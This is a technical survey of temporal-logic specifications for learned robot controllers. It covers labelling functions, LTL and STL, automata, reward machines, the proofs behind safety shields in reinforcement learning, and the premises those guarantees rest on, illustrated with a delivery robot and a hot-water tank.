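# Temporal-logic specifications for learned controllers and the labelling of unsafe states

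## Temporal-logic rules, learned controllers and the labels that connect them

A temporal-logic specification is a rule about what a system must do over time, written as a formula that a program can check. Computer scientists first wrote such formulas for operating systems and other software. Researchers now also apply them to robots and vehicles whose controllers are trained rather than written by hand, because a formula such as "always not collision" states a requirement exactly, which a trained neural network does not. The formula does not define what counts as a collision, so a separate component, the labelling function, must determine whether the word applies in each situation.

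### The controller and its surroundings

Most work in this field models a controller's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition function P, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the controller's action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

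A policy is the rule the controller uses to choose its actions, and in current systems it is often a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the controller usually starts without knowing P. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. A discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less in this sum.

Suppose a company runs a small delivery robot that drives on pavements and crosses streets. The robot's state might include its position, its speed, the camera image and the positions of nearby people. The company wants it to follow two rules: it must always avoid collisions, and after a red light it must not enter the crossing until the light turns green.

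### From states to labels

An atomic proposition is a statement with no logical parts that is true or false at each time step. The robot needs a set AP of four propositions, *collision*, *red*, *green* and *enter*, where *enter* means that the robot is in the crossing. The labelling function L: S → 2^AP takes a state in S and returns the set of propositions true in that state, where 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) lists the subsets for two propositions, a and b, as {}, {a}, {b} and {a, b}. Four propositions give sixteen possible label sets. Some work, such as *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), attaches labels to transitions instead of states.

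L maps the robot's run through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … to a trace, the sequence L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and the formula applies only to this trace. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, point out that L therefore divides the state space into cells, one for each label set. States in the same cell are interchangeable for every formula, however different they look to an observer.

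Some propositions in that tutorial, such as "The robot is in the lab", can be checked against a floor plan, but "The robot is at a safe distance from a human" requires somebody to decide how far is safe. Papers on learning mostly pass over this difficulty. *DeepLTL* (2024) and *PlatoLTL* (2026), which both train one policy to follow many different formulas, "assume access to" a labelling function, and in one of the *DeepLTL* simulators the propositions are coloured regions of the floor. In *Do It for HER* (2026), Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating the labelling function as a black box, which they say is error-prone and makes the formulas harder to interpret.

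### Linear temporal logic

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, wanted one method of proof for both programs that finish and programs, such as operating systems, that should run forever. He reduced correctness to two notions: invariance, a property that holds throughout every execution, and eventuality, the guarantee that one situation will follow another, such as a request eventually being granted. He needed only two operators, G for "henceforth always" and F for "it will be". He mentioned robot-driving programs as a possible use but took all his examples from software, where the truth of a proposition is seldom in doubt. For example, the machine's own memory determines whether two processes are both in their critical sections (the stretches of code that only one may run at a time). For a system with finitely many states, Pnueli could assume a finite table with the value of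 every proposition in every state, but no such table is available for a robot on a pavement.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) as researchers use it today adds "next" (X) and "until" (U). Let σ be a trace and σᵢ its label set at step i. Tumova and colleagues give the standard clauses:

- An atomic proposition a holds at step i if a is in σᵢ.
- ¬φ ("not φ") holds at i if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") holds at i if both parts do.
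- X φ holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.

The remaining operators are abbreviations. F φ, "eventually φ", is short for true U φ, and G φ, "always φ", is short for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ fails at no later step. "Or" and "if … then" (→) are defined from "not" and "and" in the usual way. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first step. Operators can be nested to express richer patterns. For example, GF φ requires φ to recur forever, which suits a patrol.

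This form of LTL applies to infinite traces. For runs that end, Olivieri and colleagues use the finite-trace version, LTLf, which has the same clauses, but every step they mention must lie inside the trace. "Until green" therefore fails if the trace ends before a green light appears.

### Six steps at a crossing

The robot's rules become

G ¬collision

G (red → (¬enter U green))

and the table below holds one short trip. The builders have decided that *enter* is true when the centre of the robot is past the kerb.

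| Step | What happens | Nearest person | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot drives towards the crossing, light not yet in view | 4.0 m | {} |
| 1 | The light shows red and the robot brakes | 2.5 m | {red} |
| 2 | The robot stands still, front wheels just over the kerb, light still red | 1.5 m | {red} |
| 3 | The light turns green and the robot drives onto the road | 0.9 m | {green, enter} |
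| 4 | Halfway across, the robot brushes a pedestrian's shopping bag | 0.4 m | {green, enter} |
| 5 | The robot is on the far pavement | 2.0 m | {} |

No label set contains *collision*, so the trace satisfies the first formula. The second formula's condition applies only at steps 1 and 2, where *red* is true. *enter* is false at both steps, and the light next turns green at step 3. The robot enters at step 3 too, but φ U ψ does not require φ to hold at the step where ψ becomes true, so the trace also satisfies the second formula.

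If the builders choose a stricter condition, under which *enter* is true as soon as any part of the robot is past the kerb, only the label for step 2 changes. It becomes {red, enter}, and the second formula fails because the robot now counts as being in the crossing after a red light and before the next green. The robot's position, the formula and the policy are all unchanged.

### Thresholds and signal temporal logic

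Pnueli noticed that some requirements involve quantities, such as whether a system answers within ten milliseconds or ten seconds, and he set them aside. Signal temporal logic (STL) takes them up. Maler and Nickovic, in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004), introduced it as a logic for continuous signals, with "a static mapping from continuous domains into propositions": a labelling function, in other words, came with the logic from the start. Its atomic statements are inequalities, and its operators carry time intervals. The same two authors work through an example in a later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*. A voltage-like signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger rises, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. In symbols, with ↑ for "rises":

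G (|x| < 6 ∧ (↑trigger → F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1)))

STL also gives each formula a robustness value ρ, which measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates it. For an inequality d ≥ c, ρ is d − c. Negation flips the sign, and "and" takes the minimum of its two parts. G ("always") takes the minimum over the interval, so the worst moment determines its value, while F ("eventually") takes the maximum. According to a theorem in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), a positive value implies satisfaction and a negative value implies violation, but the theorem does not cover a value of exactly zero.

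For the delivery robot, let d be the distance to the nearest person. The smallest d in the table is 0.4 m, so the trip passes the rule G (d ≥ 0.3) with robustness 0.1. It would still pass if the rangefinder misread every distance by less than 0.1 m. Under G (d ≥ 0.5), the same trip has robustness −0.1 and fails, and the calculation can't determine which threshold is right.

### Safety and liveness

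Logicians classify specifications by how a trace can violate them. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalised a distinction that Leslie Lamport had drawn informally in 1977. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a trace that satisfies it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be extended to a trace that satisfies it. G ¬collision is a safety property, because once *collision* appears in a step's label set, no later step can undo the violation. "Eventually arrive" is a liveness property, because a robot that has not arrived yet may still do so. "Arrive within ten minutes" is a safety property, because if the robot has not arrived after ten minutes, nothing it does later can satisfy the specification.

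Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and "until" was one of their examples. The safety part of the crossing rule forbids the robot to enter between a red light and the next green. The liveness part requires that a green light follow every red one, which constrains the traffic light. If the light stays red forever, the trace violates the formula even though the robot keeps waiting. A writer who means only the prohibition needs the "weak until", W, which does not require the awaited event to occur.

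Under Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety, a "bad thing" can be anything that happens at an identifiable point. It need not be harmful, so G ¬green is as much a safety property as G ¬collision. Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definitions were correct, "because 'good things' and 'bad things' are not well-defined concepts".

### Automata and reward machines

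A learning algorithm can do little with a formula directly, so researchers usually translate it into a finite automaton, a device with a few internal states that reads one label set at a time and changes state accordingly. Three states are enough for the crossing rule: *clear*, *waiting* and *broken*.

The automaton starts in *clear*. From there, if a label set contains *red* but not *green*, it moves to *waiting*, or to *broken* if the set also contains *enter*. From *waiting*, it returns to *clear* if the label set contains *green*, and moves to *broken* if the set contains *enter* but not *green*. It never leaves *broken*. On the six-step trace, it passes through *clear*, *waiting*, *waiting*, *clear*, *clear*, *clear*. If the label set at step 2 were {red, enter}, it would move to *broken* at that step.

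A finite trace satisfies the rule if the automaton stops in an accepting state, here *clear*. Infinite traces require a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if it visits accepting states infinitely often. In the diagram, a run that reaches *broken* violates the safety part of the rule, and a run that stays in *waiting* forever violates the liveness part. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, showed how to identify both kinds of property from the structure of Büchi automata in general. For MDPs, researchers often prefer a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) defines this as an automaton in which a run may make at most one free jump, from an initial part into the part with the accepting states, and the labels determine every other move. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic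 RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) describes progression, which avoids the need for a prebuilt automaton by rewriting the formula after each label set into whatever remains to be fulfilled.

Either way, the controller gains a memory. If a bus briefly hides the traffic light, whether the robot may go depends on the light it saw last, which the current camera image does not show. Pairing each MDP state s with the automaton state q adds the missing information. The pairs form a larger MDP, the product, in which rewards depend only on the current situation, so standard reinforcement learning applies. A reward machine is a finite automaton that also gives reward according to the progress of the task; one for the crossing rule might deduct a point on the move into *broken*. Users can build a reward machine directly or derive it from a formula. Olivieri and colleagues note that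 in both cases someone must separately implement the map from MDP states to propositions. Robustness values also depend on history, and *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) handles this with a reward machine whose memory includes clock readings.

Memory also prolongs the effect of a bad label. One spurious *enter* during a red light sends the automaton to *broken* for the rest of the run. If the robot observes the red light only once and the label is missed, the automaton stays in *clear*, and the robot may then drive into traffic without the automaton recording a violation.

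### Three ways to fail

A robot can do something its owners meant to forbid, while every check reports success, for three different reasons.

The formula can be wrong even when every label is correct. Without the outer G, red → (¬enter U green) applies only to step 0, when the light was not in view, so the trip satisfies it whatever the robot does later. If two symbols are swapped, G ¬collision becomes ¬G collision, which a robot satisfies unless it is colliding at every step. The strong "until" causes the opposite error, a false alarm, because if a broken lamp never turns green, the formula is violated even when the robot waits.

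A definition error is an error in the condition that determines when a label applies. At step 4 the robot brushed a shopping bag. If the builders define *collision* as a contact force above the bumper switch's threshold, the label stays off and G ¬collision holds, though the pedestrian may well call the contact a collision. A condition that counts every touch would label the contact with the bag as a collision, but also every brush against an overhanging hedge. Even if the sensor works perfectly under either condition, people can disagree about which one matches the word.

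In a detection error, the condition is sound but the instrument reports it wrongly, as when low sun washes out the red lamp and the camera's classifier detects no light at steps 1 and 2. *Time to Reason* (2026) describes an industrial case with the rule "do not package until inspection has been completed", where misclassified images lead to a wrong verdict on compliance. The paper uses the disagreement between the verdict and the known outcome to retrain the classifier. This requires knowing whether each sequence complied.

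Different errors can have the same symptoms. The extra *enter* at step 2 came from a stricter definition, but a position estimate off by the length of a wheelbase would produce the same label set and the same verdict. A thought experiment separates the causes. If the robot had perfect sensors, there would be no detection errors. If the people who wanted the rule also applied its words to every situation themselves, there would be no definition errors either. Any remaining errors would come from the formula.

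Grounding a proposition requires both choosing a condition and finding a way to detect it, and success at one is no evidence of success at the other. The literature does not always keep these steps apart, partly because papers use "grounding" for either one. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) uses it to mean replacing an abstract proposition with a named condition, and notes that earlier work often conflates its terms. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments* treats grounding as a classification problem with one class per proposition.

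A condition can be placed in either the label or the formula. Olivieri and colleagues want to move conditions into the formula, where everyone can inspect them. Their warehouse robot has reached its object when (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r², the item's identifier is H123 and its weight is below 10. This removes hand-written code between the state and the formula and makes the choice of r visible, but someone still has to choose r. A number that doesn't match what people mean by "at the object" or "too close" is a definition error, even inside an STL formula.

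### Logic or labels

Whether the formulas or the labels are harder to get right determines where effort should go. Better notation, translation tools and review help when people misread formulas. Bad label definitions need debate among the people affected and data about what injures them, while bad detection needs sensors and training data. It also determines how much a proof is worth, because a theorem that a policy or a shield (a component that blocks unsafe actions) keeps *collision* out of the trace is about label sets.

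The evidence includes theorems about shields, learned policies and classifiers, which state what they assume about the labels. In simulator experiments, researchers can supply error-free labels or corrupt them on purpose. Recent work tries similar rules on agents built from language models, and other studies test how well people and language models write and check formulas. Aviation and road-traffic standards show how regulators defined "unsafe" in measurable terms, and records from deployed automated vehicles show which component failed in real traffic. There is also a philosophical doubt about whether "harm", the label that matters most, can be an atomic proposition at all.

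## What is proved about shields that block unsafe actions

A shield checks a learned controller's actions and blocks those that could lead to a violation of a formula. It matters most during training, because a reinforcement learner discovers what actions do by trying them and is penalized for a crash only after it happens. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to compute a shield before training from a safety formula and a rough model of the environment. They proved that, assuming the labels are correct, the formula holds during and after training, however much the controller has learned.

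### From a formula to a list of permitted actions

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Once a second, a controller opens or closes the inflow valve. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, a closed one lets in nothing, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The controller has to learn how to save energy, without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. Four rules apply throughout:

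G (level > 0)

G (level < 100)

G ((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

G ((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. *Open* and *close* are the controller's actions, so the trace here records actions as well as labels.

The synthesis program first translates the rules into a safety automaton. A trace satisfies the rules as long as the automaton never enters its error state, which works like *broken* in the automaton for the crossing rule. For the tank, the automaton has to record the valve's last setting and how many more seconds the valve must keep it (0, 1 or 2), which makes six combinations. Only safety properties have such an automaton, so the delivery robot's crossing rule would need the weak "until".

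The program also needs an abstraction, a finite model of what the surroundings can do, without probabilities. The model must include every behaviour that can occur, and it may include some that never do. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of the tank simple enough to work through by hand. The level is a whole number from 0 to 100. Each second it changes by 0, +1 or +2 if the valve is open, and by 0 or −1 if it is closed.

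The product of the automaton and the abstraction has one state for each pair of their states. In state (94, closed, 0), the tank holds 94 litres and the valve is closed but free to open. In state (96, open, 2), the tank holds 96 litres and the valve must stay open for two more seconds. With 99 safe levels and six valve conditions, there are 594 states in which no rule is broken. Alshiekh and colleagues use a slightly different model and get 602 states in total.

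The program then treats the product as a game between the controller and the environment. Each second, the controller picks an action and the environment picks any outcome that the abstraction allows. The controller wins if the play never reaches the error state. The game models the environment as an opponent because the guarantee has to hold for every allowed outcome, including the worst.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in Communications of the ACM, explains how to solve this game by working backwards. The program starts with the set of unsafe states. It then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the play into the set, whichever action the controller takes, until it reaches a fixed point, where there are no more states to add. The states outside the final set form the winning region. The running time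 grows linearly with the size of the game.

For the tank, the unsafe states are those with 0 or 100 litres. The first round adds six states. These are the states with 98 or 99 litres in which the valve must stay open for at least one more second, because two more litres would reach 100, and the states with 1 litre in which the valve must stay closed. The second round adds (96, open, 2), (97, open, 2) and (2, closed, 2). A third round adds nothing, so the controller can keep the tank safe from 585 of the 594 states.

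The shield permits an action if every possible outcome lies in the winning region. The table shows how this works near the limits.

| State | Worst levels after *open* | Worst levels after *close* | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (93, closed, 0) | 95, 97, 99, then the valve can close | No danger | Both |
| (94, closed, 0) | 96, 98, 100 | No danger | *close* |
| (98, open, 0) | 100 | No danger | *close* |
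| (4, open, 0) | No danger | 3, 2, 1, then the valve can open | Both |
| (3, open, 0) | No danger | 2, 1, 0 | *open* |

At 94 litres with the valve closed, the shield blocks *open* three seconds before an overflow could happen, because one second later the controller might no longer be able to prevent it. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same limit for their shield, which never lets the valve open above 93 litres.

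### Why the learner does not matter

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield correct if, in every run that the MDP, the shield and the learner can produce together, the trace of labels and actions satisfies the formula and the shield always leaves at least one action available. The proof follows the run one step at a time. The run starts in the winning region. Every state in that region has an action that keeps the run inside it whatever the environment does, because the backward calculation removes any state without one. The shield permits only such actions, so the run never leaves the region and never reaches the error state.

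This proof holds for any learner that chooses from the permitted list, even one that is untrained or was trained to flood the house, because each step covers every action on the list. The definition in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit by requiring safety "for every learned controller".

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. Without this property, a correct shield could be useless because it blocked far more than necessary. For any action that the shield blocks, they construct another MDP that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far. In that MDP, taking the action leads to a violation with a probability above zero, however the learner behaves afterwards. The shield has no information that distinguishes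 this MDP from the actual one, so it has to block the action. With a more detailed abstraction, it might be able to allow the action.

These guarantees hold only while the surroundings behave as the abstraction allows. The game counts any other behaviour as a win for the controller. Suppose the valve leaks and the level rises while it is closed. The model does not allow this rise, so the play moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, from which the controller cannot lose. Every action then counts as winning, so the shield permits all of them and no longer protects the tank, even though the valve has failed. Alshiekh and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a shield need only work in surroundings that match its model, and that such an event at least exposes the model as wrong.

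A wrong label may not give even that warning. The proof concerns the output of an "observer function" f, which is the labelling function in this construction. Suppose f is a gauge that reads 6 litres too low. At a reading of 93 the shield permits *open*, although the tank holds 99 litres. The tank soon overflows and the reading stays at 94, which the abstraction allows because inflow and outflow can balance. Every reading stays between 1 and 99, so the theorem holds for the readings even though the tank is overflowing. This is a detection error, but a definition error can have the same result with a perfect gauge. If the tank has an overflow pipe at 96 litres, for example, "level < 100" is the wrong condition for "does not overflow".

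### Filtering the choice or correcting it

Engineers can place the shield before or after the controller's choice. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the controller choose freely and replaces the action if it is not on the list. At (94, closed, 0), a pre-shield offers only *close*, while a post-shield sends *close* to the valve if the controller picks *open*. Both use the same winning region and give the same guarantee. The terms are not quite settled, since Corsi and colleagues use "pre" for shielding during training and "post" for shielding during deployment.

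Pre-shields suit learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, and according to Könighofer and colleagues, several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield also works with a finished policy, even one that has no information about the shield. During training, however, if the learner picks *open* and the post-shield sends *close* to the valve instead, it is unclear which action earned the reward.

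Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to update the learner when the shield replaces *open* with *close*. The learner can record a penalty for *open*, which teaches it to avoid the action but does not guarantee that it will. Or it can credit *open* with the reward that *close* earned, which gives it no reason to avoid *open*. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports the same conclusion from experiments in which policies trained with a shield usually behaved less safely once it was removed than policies trained without one. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the learner rank actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one, which interferes less with the learner's preferences.

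A learner can still converge to the best policy its shield allows. The shield and the original MDP together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on MDPs in general also converges on this one. Convergence generally requires the learner to have access to the shield's internal state, and a post-shield must choose replacement actions by a rule that doesn't change over time. Neither condition is necessary for safety.

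### When some risk is unavoidable

The game treats unlikely outcomes the same as likely ones. In the version by Waga and colleagues, an open valve adds the full two litres with probability 1/4 each second. Opening it at 94 litres therefore leads to an overflow with probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64, or about 1.6%, but the shield still blocks the action. This does little harm in the tank example. On a busy pavement, however, almost any movement could end in a collision if a pedestrian did something strange enough, so the winning region might be empty.

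Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the worst case with probabilities. Their setting has one controlled agent among others that it does not control, such as a forklift in a warehouse with other forklifts. They first record how the others move in small training areas and turn the counts into probabilities. This gives an MDP of the safety-relevant part of the world, which leaves out rewards and is many orders of magnitude smaller than the full model. A model checker, a program that calculates how likely a formula is to hold in such a model, then assigns each action α in state s a value:

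val(s, α) = the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve after taking α in s

Let opt(s) be the smallest of these values in state s. The shield permits α if

δ · val(s, α) ≤ opt(s)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest possible risk. If the safest action has a 2% risk, the limit is 4%, and if the safest action has a 30% risk, the limit is 60%. Because the threshold is relative, the safest action always passes, so the shield never leaves the controller without a move. The rule is strict at the other extreme. If some action carries no risk, as *close* does at 94 litres, the shield blocks every action that carries any, for every δ above zero.

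In their review, Könighofer and colleagues call an action safe if its value over the next h steps is at most a fixed limit ε. With ε = 0.03, the shield would let the valve open at 94 litres but block it at 95 litres, where the risk rises to 7/64, or about 11%. Some states may have no action that meets a fixed limit, so designers have to specify a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action.

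With either threshold, the guarantee is much weaker than that of the game. The value of an action assumes that the controller makes the safest possible choices afterwards, but the shield doesn't force it to. Jansen and colleagues prove that the shield never removes the safest continuation, so the values remain achievable, but they acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may still violate the formula with high probability. The review illustrates this with a chain of four decisions. Action A is harmless, action B leads to disaster with probability 0.1, and the total risk must not exceed 0.1. The controller can therefore take B only once. However, the shield evaluates each decision as if the controller will choose A afterwards, so it permits B every time. A controller that takes B all four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of disaster.

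A stricter shield could record that the controller has already used B and then block it, but such shields are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, since they count past risks that did not materialize. The shield could also block B altogether, which works in this example, but in general this approach often blocks every action. Jansen and colleagues mention a third design, which assumes the worst later choices instead of the best. Its limit would hold whatever the controller did, but the shield might permit no action.

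They also calculate only a fixed number of steps ahead, ten in their experiments. Over unlimited time, even a small recurring risk often adds up to certainty, and errors in the learned model accumulate as the horizon grows. The values give no guarantee beyond the horizon, so a controller can take permitted steps into a position where every available action is dangerous.

### When the shield cannot see everything

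The shields discussed so far require the exact state. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) drop this requirement in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their model is a partially observable MDP, in which each state produces observations with certain probabilities and different states can produce the same observation.

The shield tracks the belief support, the set of all states the system could be in given the actions and observations so far. After each action, the shield works out every state that could follow from the current set and discards those that could not have produced the new observation. This requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities. A belief support is winning if some policy can avoid the bad states with certainty from it. This does not depend on how likely each state in the set is, so the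 proof doesn't need probabilities either. The shield permits an action only if every belief support that could follow is winning.

Suppose the gauge on the tank can be wrong by one litre either way. A first reading of 93 means the tank holds 92, 93 or 94 litres. Opening the valve would be safe at 92 and 93 but not at 94, so the shield blocks it until the reading falls to 92 or later readings rule out 94. Giving the learner this set of possible levels, called the belief support, would not by itself ensure safety, because the set does not show where an action could lead.

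Carr and colleagues prove that every policy that follows the shield satisfies any specification that only requires the controller to avoid certain states. If the specification also requires reaching a goal, their proof requires the policy to be fair, meaning that in any state it visits infinitely often, it takes every permitted action infinitely often. A policy that gives each permitted action positive probability is fair. Without this condition, a controller could move back and forth between two safe states forever and never reach the goal.

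The guarantees hold even if the transition probabilities and rewards in the shield's model are wrong. To guarantee reaching a goal, the shield needs a model with exactly the transitions that are possible in reality, but the guarantee of avoiding bad states still holds if the model also contains transitions that never occur. (The paper's sentence introducing this last result states the inclusion the wrong way round, but the formal definition is clear.) The theorems also assume that the model is exact about which observations each state can produce. If the gauge on the tank can be wrong by two litres and the model allows for only one, the true level may not be in the belief support, and the guarantee no longer applies.

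### When the rules change during the run

A robot that explores an unknown building doesn't know in advance where the obstacles are, so its specification changes whenever it sees a new one. Solving a new game each time takes too long, and solving every possible game beforehand is infeasible because a view divided into 400 grid cells has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements of obstacles.

Corsi and colleagues compute one small shield for each cell, as if that cell held the only obstacle. When the robot sees obstacles in several cells, the program takes the intersection of their shields, which contains only the actions that all of them permit. This can leave some states with no permitted action. For example, in a tank of only 7 litres, with 1 litre left and the valve closed and free to switch, the shield against running dry permits only *open*, while the shield against overflowing permits only *close*.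 The program removes such dead ends, then the actions that might lead to them, and continues backwards until no dead ends remain. Corsi and colleagues prove that a controller that never gets stuck satisfies all the rules together exactly when it chooses only actions from the intersection.

To avoid obstacles beyond the robot's range of vision, the program forbids the robot to touch the edge of the visible area. At each step it tries to compute a new shield for the new view. If that shield cannot guarantee safety from the robot's present position, the program keeps the old one, which is safe because it confines the robot to an area it has already seen. The theorem that a safe action always exists assumes that obstacles never move, so it would not cover a pavement with pedestrians.

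### What each guarantee assumes

The table lists the premises of each safety guarantee. The premises about the labels apply when the guarantee covers the world and not only the readings.

| Guarantee | Premises about the model | Premises about the labels | Premises about the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues: the trace always satisfies the safety formula | The surroundings form an MDP; the abstraction includes all behaviour that can occur; the run starts in the winning region | The observer function reports the true condition at every step; each condition matches what people mean | None |
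| Jansen and colleagues: the achievable risk after a permitted action is at most 1/δ times the lowest possible | The transition probabilities are right, including those learned for other agents; the claim covers a fixed number of steps | The set of unsafe states is right; the shield knows the current state | Makes the safest choices from then on |
| Carr and colleagues: the controller never enters a bad state | The model includes all possible transitions; the run starts from a winning belief support | The set of bad states is right; the model of observations is exact | None |
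| Carr and colleagues: the controller also reaches its goal | The model has exactly the possible transitions; the run starts from a winning belief support | As above, and the set of goal states is right | Fair |
| Corsi and colleagues: the robot never hits an obstacle | The motion model and its limits on disturbances are right; obstacles stay still; a shield exists at the start | The shield detects all obstacles in view and places them in the right cells | None |

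All the constructions also require the shield to act at every step where it is needed. In the table, "none" means the controller can do anything the shield permits.

Some of the model premises can be checked before deployment. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how to verify that a shield can find a safe action in every state, for robots whose positions and movements vary continuously. Other model premises can fail visibly, as when the tank level rises with the valve closed. The synthesis algorithms do not test the label premises. They take the set of unsafe states as an input, and the proofs would be equally valid if that set were badly chosen.

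### Drawbacks and replies

In their review, Könighofer and colleagues name three drawbacks, one of which is computation. A realistic MDP can have too many states to solve, even after the designers leave out every feature irrelevant to safety, such as a drone's destination. The best current methods handle billions of states, but they concede that real applications may need far more. The online shields of Könighofer and colleagues avoid most of this work by using the time between two decisions to analyse only the states that the agent could reach soon. But these shields guarantee nothing beyond a few steps, and their computing time has no upper limit, so the agent must be able to wait for the result.

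A shield can also hinder learning. A learner that never sees an unsafe state may understand its task less well, and an overcautious shield may rule out the best policy. The authors reply that shields often speed up learning, because the learner wastes no time on disasters, and that designers can loosen a probabilistic shield as the learner improves. Carr and colleagues suggest phasing the shield out after training when a violation would be unfortunate but not critical, though this gives up the guarantee.

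Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the review, point out in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that people often find a shield's decisions as hard to interpret as those of the network it supervises. This problem, which the review does not list, makes errors in the formula or the labels harder to notice, because an engineer who sees the shield block an action may not be able to tell why.

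The remaining drawback the review lists is that shielding depends on a model. Alshiekh and colleagues had already argued that this is unavoidable, because without some model of when an action is unsafe, there is no way to know what to block. Waga and colleagues instead learn the model during training, but a shield built this way can only reduce violations, not prevent them all, because the learner has to experience some first.

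Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield can keep the system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure "that an object is correctly classified by a vision system". They suggest treating sensors as parts that fail with some probability and including that probability in the MDP. The calculation then covers detection errors, if someone has measured how often they occur in the conditions where the system will operate. It does not cover definition errors, because a sensor that correctly reports a badly chosen condition has not failed.

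## What is proved about learning a policy from a temporal-logic formula

A shield blocks dangerous actions, but the controller still has to learn which of the remaining ones to take. Researchers can use a formula for this too, by training the controller to maximise the probability that its trace satisfies the formula. An early translation from formulas into rewards could favour the wrong policy, and a later one fixed this problem. Researchers have also proved that, for formulas such as G ¬collision, no amount of training fixed in advance guarantees a good policy in every environment. All these results assume that the labels are correct.

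### From a formula to a product

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise sums or averages of rewards, so a formula must first be translated into rewards. The usual translation starts from the product MDP, whose states pair an MDP state with a state of the formula's automaton. The learner does not need the transition function P to work with the product, because it can run the MDP and the automaton side by side and record both states (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023, *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*).

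The automaton has to suit a controller that cannot see the future. The formula FG depot, for example, requires the robot to enter its depot eventually and stay there for good. A deterministic Büchi automaton cannot express this, because nothing in the trace so far shows whether the present stay is the last. A general nondeterministic automaton can guess, but the right guess may depend on steps that have not happened yet. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton needs only one guess. For FG depot, the guess is that the robot will never leave the depot again, and the run fails if it does. In the product, making this guess is an extra action, and the learner chooses when to take it.

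*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses limit-deterministic automata for which the best probability of success in the product of the MDP and the automaton equals the best probability of satisfying the formula in the original MDP. Success in the product means taking marked transitions, called accepting transitions, infinitely often. With probability 1, a run eventually settles in an end component, a set of states in which the controller can stay forever and keep visiting every one of them. If the component contains an accepting transition, the controller can take that transition infinitely often. An optimal policy therefore maximizes the probability of reaching such a component and keeps taking accepting transitions once there.

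### Rewards that favour the wrong policy

Giving one point for every accepting transition can make a learner prefer a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula. Hahn and colleagues show this by comparing two policies. The first is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps. With probability 0.5, the second takes one at every step; otherwise it never takes any. The formula requires only that accepting transitions keep recurring, however rarely, so the first policy satisfies it with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5. Their average rewards per step are 0.1 and 0.5, so a learner that maximises reward picks the second.

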